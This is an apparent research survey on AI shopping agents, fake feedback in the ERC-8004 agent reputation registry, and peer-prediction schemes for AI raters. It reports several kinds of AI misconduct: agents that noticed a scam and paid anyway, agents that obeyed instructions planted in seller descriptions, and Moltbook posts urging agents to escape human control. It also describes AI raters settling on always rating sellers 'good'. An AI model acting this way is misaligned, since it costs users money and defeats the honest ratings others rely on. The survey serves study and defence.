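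Popularity claims can also lead agents to the wrong product. In the shopping tasks of *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered every model's accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Shulman's thesis tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that shops through a web browser. Signs of popularity could make it choose the more expensive of two equally rated products, while scarcity messages had little effect.

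Many of these tests reduce shopping to a single choice between a few products. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) used two-product choices to study the effects of ratings, prices, the order of the products and persuasive messages, and it acknowledges that the exact effects may not carry over to richer settings. A real buyer could read reviews or search elsewhere.

### Taking the first offer

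A buyer that decides too early may never compare sellers' scores. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents acting for up to 100 customers search among 300 restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and a purchase missing even one of them is worth nothing. The market has no rating system, so the experiment shows only how buyers search and choose without ratings.

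Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most, still chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer. The order of search results mattered much less, and when three identical businesses appeared in different orders, the leading models chose the business in each position about equally often.

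If all the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first one. But the agents did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The researchers suggest that longer lists lead agents to contact unsuitable businesses, whose offers may then arrive first. On a real platform, a fraudster that answered within a second could benefit from agents' habit of taking the first offer, whatever its reputation score.

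In another test, Bansal and colleagues added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions, including invented awards and customer reviews, warnings about contaminated food at rival restaurants, and planted instructions to AI readers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although forceful planted instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulator. Invented awards and reviews also won extra payments from the two small models.

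### Which failures shrink with newer models?

Newer models make fewer simple mistakes when comparing products. In the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, GPT-4o missed a rating advantage of 0.1 in 71.7% of trials, against about 15% for the newer GPT-4.1. Crude manipulation also seems to work less well on newer models, since GPT-4o was much easier to manipulate than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the two small open models were also recent, so a model's size may matter as much as its age.

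There is less evidence of progress on bias from the position and order of offers. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the top row of the page instead of the bottom row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, but it was also among the models that always took the first offer in some conditions.

Models from 2026 still fall for fraud. Scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026). *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. Each site showed an important sign of fraud before the final step, but the six models still took that step, such as paying, in 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of runs.

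The agents could usually recognise the scams. When Wu and colleagues asked them directly whether a site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the fraudulent sites, including 95% of those that had previously deceived them. In 45% of the runs where a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Agents that raised concerns but continued mostly cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees.

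A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams reduced deception by 24 percentage points among the three models that received it. It also reduced the share of tasks they completed on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling them that the payments were real and irreversible changed deception by only 1 point. Buyers in the Lemon Market also avoided more fraud when a cautious prompt warned them to look for it.

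A less formal test from November 2026 suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models completed 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them, but Claude Opus never did. Four of the six models in *ScamWorld* were from their makers' cheaper, faster ranges, so the strongest models might do better there too.

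Better models may still not check a seller's reputation unless it appears beside the offer. After the sign of fraud appeared, the agent opened a page of reviews, terms, contact details or company information in only 13 of the 492 runs in which a scam succeeded. When Wu and colleagues told Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash that they could consult other websites, neither did so in any of 100 runs.

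## How much of the reputation recorded for AI agents is fake?

A buyer gains nothing by checking a seller's record if the seller wrote it. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agents' identities and feedback, makes it easy for sellers to write their own feedback, but also makes the practice easy to study because every record is public. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the ERC-8004 feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. On two of them, groups of accounts funded from a common source wrote more than 90% of the feedback. Almost none of the feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. It is much less clear how much of the feedback was meant to deceive buyers.

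### What ERC-8004 records

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so nobody can quietly alter or delete an entry. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed using one to help agents from different organisations find and assess each other. The system went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later. It has three registries, which are programs that anyone can use for a small transaction fee:

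- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that lists its services. The number is a token that the owner can sell. Feedback is attached to the number, so whoever buys the token gets the agent's reputation too.
- The reputation registry stores feedback about agents.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as having someone else repeat the job. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the three blockchains.

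A feedback record contains the agent's number, the address of the reviewer's wallet (an account on the blockchain), a numerical value, and two free-form tags that reviewers can use to name what the value measures, such as "quality" or "uptime". It can also link to a file with further details, such as proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke their feedback, but the record remains visible.

The registry rejects feedback that comes from the wallet of the agent's owner or of anyone the owner has authorised to operate the agent. This rule stops very little, because the registry identifies people only by their wallets and a new wallet is free. An owner can open a second wallet, send it a few cents for fees and praise the agent from there. Gatta and colleagues distinguish protocol identity from economic identity. The registry shows an agent's token, but not which person or company profits from the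 agent.

Earlier designs were stricter. In the 2025 draft, an agent had to authorise each customer before that customer could give feedback. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept that rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. According to that draft, authorisation would only partly reduce spam, since an owner can authorise its own fake customers. The rule would still have kept strangers from posting false bad reviews, but an agent could also have used it to exclude customers it expected to complain. The registries now in use have neither the authorisation rule nor the score limit.

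The standard also has no official reputation score. Anyone can ask the registry for a plain average of an agent's feedback, limited to the reviewers and tags they choose. The specification warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and says other developers are expected to build systems that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues report that no such systems exist yet.

### Many registrations, few working agents

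The table gives the study's main results.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
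| Feedback written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the registered agents seem to offer a working service. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. On BSC, most had a valid file, but it rarely listed a service. The same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears on 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC. Xiong and colleagues say in their summary that the 3%, 4% and 15% had a live service, but they only checked that the file listed one, so the share of agents that would have answered a customer may be lower.

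Empty registrations are not necessarily dishonest, since an owner may reserve an identity before the agent is ready, and some platforms register agents for their users. An account associated with Nookplot, one such platform, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. But agents that start out empty usually stay empty. Of the Ethereum agents that added a file after registering, 92% did so within a day. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little activity.

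Counts of feedback records differ widely between studies, mainly because the studies cover different blockchains. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 527,270 records across 26 blockchains as of 3 August 2026. Base had 79% of them and Ethereum only 3,209, so a study that reports fewer than 4,000 records probably covers Ethereum alone. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), which covers a shorter period, has 930 entries with at least one tag.

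Some of the later totals are lower than the earlier ones. Jin and colleagues counted 11,705 records on BSC, while Xiong and colleagues had counted 29,444 in May. Blockchain records don't disappear, so the two teams must have counted differently. Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public statistics service, whereas Xiong and colleagues read the records themselves.

### Why the average rating can't be trusted

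Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it. They conclude that ERC-8004 meets none of them.

An average rating is meaningful only if the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. Reviewers have used the value field for marks out of 5, 10 and 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of these gave an agent's revenue. If an agent has ten ratings of 80 and one record stating that it earned $1,600, its average is 218, although nobody has lied. Averaging only the records that share a tag doesn't always help. On Ethereum, reviewers used the tag "review" for both five-point and hundred-point scales, so a 5 could be the best possible mark or close to the worst.

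A few reviewers must not be able to move the average wherever they like. The registry accepts values as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, someone who wants the average to be t can submit one more record with the value

x = (n + 1) × t − n × m.

For example, an agent with nine ratings and an average of 60 would reach an average of 95 with one more rating of 410 (10 × 95 − 9 × 60). The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

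Limiting each value to 100 would prevent this trick, but it would make little difference because most agents have so few ratings. Xiong and colleagues assumed that a buyer might trust an agent once its average reached 90. The median agent on each blockchain could reach that average with one more rating of 100. The agent with nine ratings averaging 60 would need 27 more, which would cost about seven cents on Base.

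Each record must also reflect a real transaction or task. On every blockchain, at least 98.7% of the records had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Reviewers may not have bothered to include these, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever paid anyone with the type of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Most of the feedback on Base therefore can't have come from wallets that paid through x402, though some of the other reviewers may have used free services or paid from another wallet.

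Finally, changing a score should cost more than the change is worth. At the median fee, all 122,798 records on Base would have cost about $330. Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of one record, $0.0027, with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with traceable payments, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a record. This total leaves out payments made through escrow or into wallets shared by several agents. However, it covers everything an agent had earned, while a false rating would bring in only some extra business. The comparison therefore shows that false ratings are cheap, but not that they are profitable.

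The scores also appear to be a poor measure of the agents' quality. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base. If the ratings reflected quality, agents that scored well on one blockchain should usually have scored well on the other, but the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is partly because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves few differences to compare.

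### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new wallet can't pay a transaction fee until someone sends it money. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet and grouped wallets whose funding led back to the same source. If wallet A first funded wallet B, and B first funded wallet C, then B and C belong to the same group. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same address funded wallets on each.

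This method can flag people who have no connection to each other. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay its customers' withdrawals from one ordinary wallet, which then becomes the first funder of thousands of strangers. A platform that gives new users a little money for fees creates the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that hold and send money) as funders, which removes some of these cases, but they give no false-positive rate. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns", which is a better description than "fake accounts".

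Payment records give a reason for caution about treating flagged reviews as fake. On Base, 770 feedback records came with a claimed proof of payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as for records without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such claims are no sign of honesty, because the registry doesn't check them. But they also report that 669 of the records contained a payment code, and that each code matched a real transfer. All but one of these transfers went to the escrow account of a single platform, the Agent Commerce Protocol. Even if flagged reviewers wrote all 101 records without a code, they also wrote 612 that came with a real payment. Some operators may have been paying their own agents, or many of these reviewers may have been real customers whose wallets had been funded by the same service.

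The method also misses operators who fund each wallet from a different source or through a smart contract. One operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction, a pattern that 80 independent customers would be very unlikely to produce.

Some of the flagged groups look just as artificial. On Ethereum, nine wallets with the same funder wrote 90 records about only three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. On BSC, twenty wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, including 6,295 within 24 hours. Those 21,863 records are about three quarters of all the feedback on BSC, and writing them would have cost around $92 at the median fee.

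The BSC figures therefore depend heavily on how one interprets a single group. If it were a legitimate monitoring service, the share of suspicious feedback would fall from 96% to about 22%. The share of agents left without any feedback would fall from 78% to no lower than about 71%, because the group rated only 312 of the 4,310 agents.

Even if many of the flags are wrong, most of this feedback should not count as independent opinions. Very few reviewers on Base had ever paid for anything through x402, regardless of who had funded them. On BSC, 76 wallets wrote all the feedback, an average of 387 records each.

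### Fraud, testing or reward-seeking?

A seller that fakes feedback to attract customers would probably give its own agent high scores, and only if the agent had something to sell. Feedback on Ethereum fits this pattern best. Among agents that also had feedback from other reviewers, the flagged feedback raised the average score by a median of 11 points. For agents that listed a service, the median was 15.9 points, and flagged reviewers had rated 81% of these agents. They had rated fewer than 9% of agents with no link to a registration file.

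On BSC, the flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points. The group of twenty wallets gave a score of 70 in nearly three quarters of its records, which is an odd score to choose for either promoting an agent or ruining it. On Base, the median effect was only 0.2 points. Flagged reviewers there had rated 98.5% of the agents with no link to a file and 94.4% of the agents that listed a service. Customers can't hire an agent that gives no way to contact it, so praising one would do little to cheat them.

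Other motives would explain these patterns better. Developers may have been testing their software on the live system, since each record costs less than a cent. People may also have been hoping for free tokens, which new blockchain projects sometimes give to early users based on their activity. BSC shows some sign of this, since 83% of the web services there that Xiong and colleagues could classify concerned rewards and task farming. However, that figure covers what agents advertised, not why anyone rated them.

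A third possibility is that some reviewers are automated rating services. Many of the tags on Base refer to risk, including "trustscore", "contractrisk" and "counterparty". A company that scanned every registered agent and posted its results from several wallets would look like a coordinated group under this method. Its scores might be accurate, but a buyer who averaged them would be counting one opinion many times. Other records seem to be simple logs. All 2,946 Base records with the tag "trade" had the value 0, and all 957 with the tag "miner-vouch" had the value 1.

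Xiong and colleagues did not estimate how much of the flagged feedback had each motive. Their evidence supports the claim that most feedback on BSC and Base came from a few operators or automated systems, but not that all of that feedback was fraudulent.

### Did any buyers rely on the scores?

The study does not test whether false feedback cost anyone money. The scores it describes as inflated are averages over all reviewers, which buyers are not supposed to use under the specification. A buyer that already knew some trustworthy reviewers could ask for their feedback alone, but a new buyer wouldn't know whom to include.

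Buyers may also have had too little money at stake to investigate sellers. Jin and colleagues traced 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about five and a half cents each on average. Agents would have more reason to investigate if they began to make larger purchases, and the shopping experiments suggest that they would then give ratings a lot of weight when a page displays them.

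Payment counts could measure a seller's popularity, as downloads do in an app store, but sellers can inflate them. Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 wallets that received payments and 16,892 that made them, so a seller with many paying customers would stand out. A seller can also pay itself from a second wallet, though. It gets the money back and loses only the fees, so raising its payment count can be as cheap as raising its ratings.

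Zhang and colleagues simulated this problem with payment rules that based trust in a seller on the number or total value of its dealings. With 10,000 fake accounts vouching for a seller, the rules approved 10,000 times as much in payments as with one. This follows directly from adding up the fake accounts' dealings, and the same would happen with any popularity count that treats each account as a separate person.

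### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

- Define one test of whether an agent is active, and hide inactive agents from searches.
- Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and create one standard tag for overall ratings.
- Replace the plain average with a median or an average that ignores extreme values, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One wallet on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
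- Require each record to refer to a real payment or task, or at least show buyers which records do.
- Make feedback more expensive as its influence grows, for example with a stake that the reviewer loses if a dispute goes against it.
- Group wallets by who funded them or by verified identity, and limit the influence of each group. The ban on rating one's own agent would then extend to every wallet that the owner had funded.

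The researchers did not build or test these changes. Fixed ranges would stop the single extreme record and would be easy to add. Nuwa, an offshoot of the standard, already limits values to between 0 and 100. The service Helixa ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base, but this protects only the buyers who use Helixa.

Using the median rating would protect an agent's score from one absurd value, but not from many fake ratings while wallets remain free. For the agent with 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, about 1,550 ratings of zero would bring the median below 90. At Base's median fee, they would cost about $4.20. Limiting each wallet to one rating would only require an attacker to create more wallets.

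Requiring a payment would exclude most of the existing feedback on Base, and it would also exclude people who had used free services. A seller could still buy from its own agent, so the effect on fraud would depend on how much of each payment it lost to fees.

Grouping wallets by funder deals more directly with fake accounts, but it has the same weakness as the method that flagged the reviewers. If a registry treated everyone who withdrew money from the same exchange as one person, it would discount reviews from many honest customers. A fraudster who knew the rule could fund each wallet from a different exchange. Verifying reviewers' identities would avoid both problems, but they would have to give up some of the anonymity that led many of them to use a blockchain.

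Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper in response to its comments. A developer's guide by Singh (2026), published in September, still describes a standard with the same three registries. Registration has continued to grow. Zhang and colleagues put the number of agent identities on blockchains at more than 550,000 by October, three times as many as Xiong and colleagues had counted in May on the three blockchains they studied.

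## Can AI agents be relied on to rate one another honestly?

Even if a platform could exclude every fake reviewer, its ratings would be useful only if the remaining reviewers judged well and reported what they thought. AI raters can fail at both. They read text written by the agents they rate, so those agents can try to influence them, and raters usually gain nothing by being accurate. A method called peer prediction is meant to reward accuracy, but it works properly only when raters make different mistakes.

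### A post that predicted its own success

Early in 2026, a post by an agent called SelfOrigin rose to the top of Moltbook. The agent wrote that the post "will get a lot of upvotes and will become #1 in general", and apologised for tricking its readers into upvoting. Spinner and Illingworth's *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* reports that the post received 26,729 upvotes, 124 downvotes and 1,955 comments.

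Spinner and Illingworth think the post worked because agents respond to confident, direct claims. They did not test this, and other explanations fit equally well. Some agents may have been following the site's advice to upvote. Others may have taken the post as a joke and played along, as people sometimes do on Reddit. We can infer little from the small number of downvotes, because agents on Moltbook hardly ever downvote anything.

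The vote counts may also be wrong. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a Moltbook post that reported a flaw in the voting system: a program could exploit it by sending many votes at once. The paper's data contain 27,269 agents up to 5 February, yet the top post has a score of 730,718, or about 27 points per agent. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which run to March, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes. The site may have corrected the highest totals or removed the posts.

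The episode shows that a post with nothing useful in it could reach the top of the ranking, but not that 26,729 agents read the prediction and acted on it. To measure the prediction's effect, someone would have to publish similar posts with and without it.

### Manipulation between agents

Zhang and colleagues also searched nine days of Moltbook posts and comments for attacks on other agents, using a program that looked for typical wording. It flagged 15,915 cases. About 32% were social engineering, meaning attempts to persuade the target, such as urging agents to free themselves from human control. Only 3.7% were prompt injection. Most of the rest were in a technical category the study calls API injection.

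The study's figures are shares of the attempts that the program detected, so they measure how common each kind of attack was, not how often it worked. They don't support the summary's claim that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection.

Attack posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. Four attack posts with scores between 585,886 and 730,718 account for much of this gap. They make up at least 56% of the attack posts' total score, a minimum that assumes all 15,915 flagged items were posts. The voting flaw may have inflated these four scores.

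The replies to attack posts are better evidence of how agents react. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of the replies as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, while 17.0% discussed the attack as a philosophical question. But a compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the figures exclude agents that obeyed or ignored an attack without replying.

Raters on such a site will come across manipulation during ordinary reading. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts and labelled 12.9% of them manipulative, a category that includes false authority, urgency and appeals to fear. Many of these posts appeared in everyday discussions of trading or software. The researchers warn that the category may be too broad, and human reviewers disagreed with the classifier most often about it. Only 1.5% of posts were labelled malicious,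 meaning scams, password theft and similar acts.

### How well do language models judge?

Developers often use one language model to grade other models' work, and researchers have studied these judges more closely than they have studied voters on Moltbook. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the most accurate model from each of several companies and used its answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models.

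The judges overrated models weaker than themselves. If a judge and the model it is rating both get the same 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and give the same wrong answer to 12 of them, the judge marks those 12 as correct. The judges also underrated stronger models, because a judge can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. Some were especially generous to models from their own company. Kim and colleagues connect this to earlier research on self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output. Their experiment shows how a similar bias can arise without favouritism, since related models tend to make the same mistakes.

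In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that graded work against written criteria gave lower marks than human raters had, possibly because the models were reluctant to award the highest marks.

A judge that cannot check the facts may prefer the worse work. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, had AI agents write translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers. Some agents tried to do the task faithfully, while others were told to distort the content or make little effort. GPT-4o-mini then judged which of two responses was better. With a reference text, it clearly favoured the faithful responses in nine of ten sets of tasks. Without one, it did so in only four, and in three it favoured the distorted or low-effort responses on average. In one case, it scored a news summary written as a conspiracy theory above one written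 by a human.

An agent that rates a research summary without opening the sources is in a weaker position than the agent that wrote it. It may also be less capable, because an owner might well give the rating task to a cheap model. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) found in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that judges did worse than guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the models that wrote the answers were 5 to 20 times their size.

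Instructions hidden in a seller's text can also mislead raters that read it, as similar instructions misled some of the AI buyers in Bansal and colleagues' shopping experiments. An agent has less to lose from giving a bad rating than from making a bad payment, so it may have even less reason to be careful when it rates.

### Paying raters to predict one another

A platform could encourage careful rating by paying for accuracy, but it often cannot tell which ratings are accurate. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a solution called peer prediction, which pays each rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report.

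This differs from paying raters to agree. In one example, half of all products are good. A good product satisfies 85% of customers and a bad one satisfies 45%. A customer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next customer will be satisfied. If the platform paid her for agreeing with the next customer, she would do better to rate the product "good".

Under peer prediction, the platform turns each report into a forecast of the other rater's report and pays for the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose a battery seller is equally likely to be good or bad, and each rater judges correctly 80% of the time. A rater that sees "good" can be 80% sure that the seller is good. The chance that another rater also saw "good" is therefore

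0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the first rater reports "good", the platform forecasts a 68% chance that the second will say "good". If the first reports "bad", the forecast is 32%. The first rater then receives

1 − (outcome − forecast)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the second rater says "good" and 0 if it says "bad". If the second rater is honest, the first can expect the following after seeing "good":

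- Telling the truth earns 0.68 × (1 − 0.32²) + 0.32 × (1 − 0.68²), or about 0.78.
- Lying earns 0.68 × (1 − 0.68²) + 0.32 × (1 − 0.32²), or about 0.65.

A rater therefore earns more by being honest, as long as the other rater is honest too. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, because the platform makes the forecast. If rating takes effort, the platform can multiply all the payments until they make the effort worthwhile. Larger payments also make raters harder to bribe. With these payments, a seller could buy a false report for anything over 0.13, which is how much more a rater earns by telling the truth than by lying.

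The platform needs to know how common good sellers are and how accurate its raters are. Raters' experiences must also be related to one another. Miller and colleagues designed the method mainly for products of fixed quality, and warn that a seller who varies the quality of its service could break the relationship between raters' experiences. Replacing the model behind an AI seller could have the same effect. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that if a rater's own experience has no bearing on how the platform scores that rater, always giving the same report scores at least as well as reporting honestly.

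A bigger problem is that always saying "good" is also a stable outcome. If every rater does this, the platform forecasts 68% each time, the other rater always says "good", and everyone earns 1 − 0.32², or about 0.90. This is more than the 0.78 they earn by being honest, and it requires no effort. A single rater that switched to saying "bad" would earn only 0.54. Economists call this an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone.

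AI raters could reach this equilibrium without conspiring. Models that tend to praise whatever they read could start there, and an owner who compared how much different versions of a rater earned would have no reason to switch to an honest one.

### Removing the reward for always saying "good"

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a scoring rule that uses several tasks to remove the reward for giving every seller the same rating. Suppose raters A and B both rate seller 1, A also rates seller 2, and B also rates seller 3. A gains a point if its report on seller 1 matches B's, and loses a point if its report on seller 2 matches B's report on seller 3. Agreement about different sellers can't come from what the raters learned about either one, so it measures how often they would agree anyway.

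If everyone always says "good", the raters agree on both comparisons and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who choose at random also earn zero on average. In the battery example, honest raters agree about the same seller 68% of the time and about different sellers 50% of the time, so they earn 0.18. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that raters earn no more in any other equilibrium than in the honest one. They could earn just as much by all swapping "good" and "bad", unless there is even a small chance that a trusted rater will report on each task.

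The reward for honesty is smaller when nearly all sellers are alike. If a share g of sellers is good and raters are correct with probability p, honest raters earn

2g(1 − g)(2p − 1)².

When 95% of sellers are good and raters are 80% accurate, this is about 0.03, so the platform would have to pay about five times as much per point as in the battery example to reward effort equally.

Luck also affects scores more than these averages show. In the battery example, an honest rater loses a point on 16% of its reports, when it disagrees with its partner about the shared seller but happens to match on the other two. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) similarly points out that an honest rater can get a negative score in a wider family of schemes, so one that mainly wants to avoid losses may still prefer to give the same answer every time.

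Many of the later schemes reward mutual information, which measures how much one rater's reports reveal about another's. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) explains that the best-known measure, Shannon's, cannot be estimated without bias from a limited number of tasks. An alternative called determinant mutual information can be. In the battery example, two honest raters both say "good" 34% of the time, both say "bad" 34% of the time, and disagree in each of the two possible ways 16% of the time. The determinant is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. It is zero if either rater always says "good".

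Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme assumes that each rater handles several similar tasks, that quality is either good or bad, and that raters can't collude because they don't know who their partners are. It also assumes that raters have only quality as a shared basis for their ratings. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a related condition as the absence of "cheap signals", which are things raters can agree on without judging quality. Suppose half of all sellers have long product descriptions, and every rater says "good" to those and "bad" to the rest. Two raters then always agree about the same seller and agree half the time about different sellers, so they earn 0.50 for ratings that are worthless to buyers.

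### Raters that share a model

Raters that run on the same model tend to misread the same things, so their ratings can agree without being accurate. The table extends the battery example to raters whose mistakes are correlated, on a platform that still assumes the mistakes are independent.

| What every rater does | Original peer prediction | Multi-task scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly, independent mistakes | 0.78 | 0.18 |
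| Reports honestly, correlation of 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Reports honestly, identical mistakes | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Always says "good" | 0.90 | 0 |
| Goes by the length of the description | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Raters who make identical mistakes earn almost three times as much in the multi-task scheme as equally accurate raters who make mistakes independently. The determinant has the same weakness, rising from 0.09 when mistakes are independent to 0.25 when they are identical.

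Shared mistakes don't make lying profitable. If all the others report what they think, a rater that reports the opposite of what it thinks still loses. But the payments no longer favour the most accurate raters. Suppose most raters share a model that is 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, and one owner uses a different model that is 90% accurate and makes independent mistakes. Paired with one of the others, the better rater agrees 74% of the time and earns 0.24, while the others earn 0.34 from one another. Its owner could earn more by switching to the common, less accurate model.

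Using models from several companies may not do much to prevent raters from making the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on more than 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Using a fitted statistical model, they estimate a rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. If this pattern holds for newer models, raters' mistakes will become more alike as the raters become more accurate.

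Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the mistakes that one decision model had made with high confidence. A second decision model, from another company, also made correlated errors in six of seven tests. The study could not determine the cause. Both kinds of judge may have learned from similar material, interpreted the criteria too literally, or lacked unwritten conventions that the human raters knew.

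### Trials with language models

Researchers have begun to apply peer prediction to language models, but the three trials described here all used models from early 2025 or before, and none had agents rate sellers or posts on a live platform.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to improve a language model's answers to exam questions. One model answered the questions, and three judges, each with about 7 billion parameters, decided whether its answers were correct. The judges earned rewards based on determinant mutual information and adjusted their verdicts over ten rounds, without any model being retrained. The majority verdict then guided the choice of answer. Accuracy reached 70.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. It reached 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set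 of school science questions, compared with 78.0%.

The gain looks smaller when the method is compared with the best single judge. Before the procedure, that judge alone scored 62.7% on MMLU and 82.9% on ARC-Challenge, while the other two were much weaker and lowered the majority-vote scores used for comparison. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, the method scored 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

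Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' mistakes are independent given the correct answer, and justify this by saying that each judge runs separately. But models that run separately can still share mistakes they learned in training. One judge was the same model that had written the answers, and another was a version of a related model.

Robertson and Koyejo asked the judge whether two texts came from the same source, rather than which was better. If the judge recognises 90% of true pairs and rejects 80% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, while guessing scores zero. A vague or invented summary is harder to match with other summaries of the same document, so its author scores lower. As in the multi-task scheme, agreement counts only if it is specific to one task.

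The researchers measured how well each method separated pairs of faithful responses from pairs in which one response was bad, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new question scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on translations and summaries, but only 0.54 on reviews of scientific papers. It beat the ordinary judge in nine of ten sets of tasks, even though the judge had a reference text. When the researchers made superficial changes to summaries of Reddit posts, such as changing capital letters or adding meaningless characters, the new question still scored 0.71 to 0.76. The ordinary judge scored 0.54 to 0.67 with a reference text and close to 0.5 without one.

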